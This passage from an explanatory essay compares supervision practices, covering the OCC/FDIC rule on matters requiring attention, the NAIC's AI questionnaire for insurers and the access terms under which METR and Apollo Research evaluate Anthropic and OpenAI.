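Under the rule, an examiner can issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. Otherwise, she has to show that the bank departed from prudent practice in a way that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. She can raise smaller weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank doesn't have to act on, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026).

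Suppose the examiner finds that the system never opened linked accounts before closing alerts. If the bank failed to file a legally required report as a result, she has a violation. If she can show only that the closures were careless, the case is harder, because a few hundred careless closures are unlikely to threaten a bank's capital or earnings. Crowell & Moring note that the possibility of a future violation isn't enough by itself. However, banks are also legally required to maintain a programme against money laundering, so a serious flaw in the process might itself be a violation.

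The rule makes supervision more like an audit, because many findings now have to pass a test of financial materiality. That test suits bad loans, which cost the bank money, but it is a poor measure of harm to other people, such as an honest café owner who loses his account or the victims of drug dealers who launder their profits through another café.

Supporters expect the change to make supervision less subjective. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* welcomes limits on examiners' discretion and notes that the definition of financial harm leaves out the quality of a bank's management, although supervisors rate it. By contrast, in an earlier speech published by OCC (2024), the agency's head at the time called supervision "a craft" that required curiosity, good judgment and "a nose for b.s."

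Examiners must now base matters requiring attention (MRAs) on objective facts and sound reasoning. For judgment-based decisions, this makes it more important to test the reviewers as well as the system. An examiner has firmer evidence if she can report that three blinded investigators separately rejected the same closures, and that these investigators caught 40 of 50 planted flaws, than if she reports only that the files looked weak to her.

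Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026) reports that the new standards also limit supervisory lookbacks. Supervisors may therefore find it harder to make a bank reopen old decisions when late outcomes cast doubt on them. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

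### Insurance regulators use a questionnaire

US insurance regulators ask companies to describe their own AI systems. In 2025 their association, the NAIC, published a draft AI Systems Evaluation Tool and planned to test it in 12 states in 2026. The draft has four parts, in which an insurer counts its AI systems, including how many affect consumers or its finances, describes its governance, details its high-risk systems, and lists the kinds of data its models use.

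Regulators can compare insurers more easily when all of them answer the same questions than when each examiner writes her own. They can also stop early, and may not need the later questions if an insurer uses AI only to summarise internal documents. The weakness is that the insurer supplies the answers, and a company that doesn't know its system is unfair can honestly describe it as well governed.

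Like the OCC's framework, the questionnaire helps regulators decide where to look. It can't establish whether an insurer should have paid a particular claim, so an examiner still has to read claim files. Insurance regulators have experience checking samples of files against error tolerances. But a tolerance is most useful for errors that a rule defines, such as a late payment. A 5% limit on unreasonable refusals would mean little until reviewers could agree on which refusals were unreasonable.

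### Access and independence

Reviewers need access to the evidence to reach sound conclusions, and they must be able to report unwelcome findings. Financial auditors get access because the client wants a clean opinion. If the client withholds records, auditors can refuse to give one, which may alarm investors, but they can't seize the records. They also risk losing the client if they are too strict, so independence rules restrict their financial ties to it. Bank supervisors have legal powers of access, but examiners who spend years at one bank may start to see things as its managers do. Their reports are confidential, so outsiders have little chance to notice this change.

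AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators similar access voluntarily. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees' in October 2026. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners at large banks but conceded that the parallel is imperfect. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

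METR can therefore tell the public more than a bank examiner usually can, but it has no legal power to demand access or order changes. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also doubts that six people can cover so much work. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice.

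*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes an additional restriction in OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, another evaluator. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
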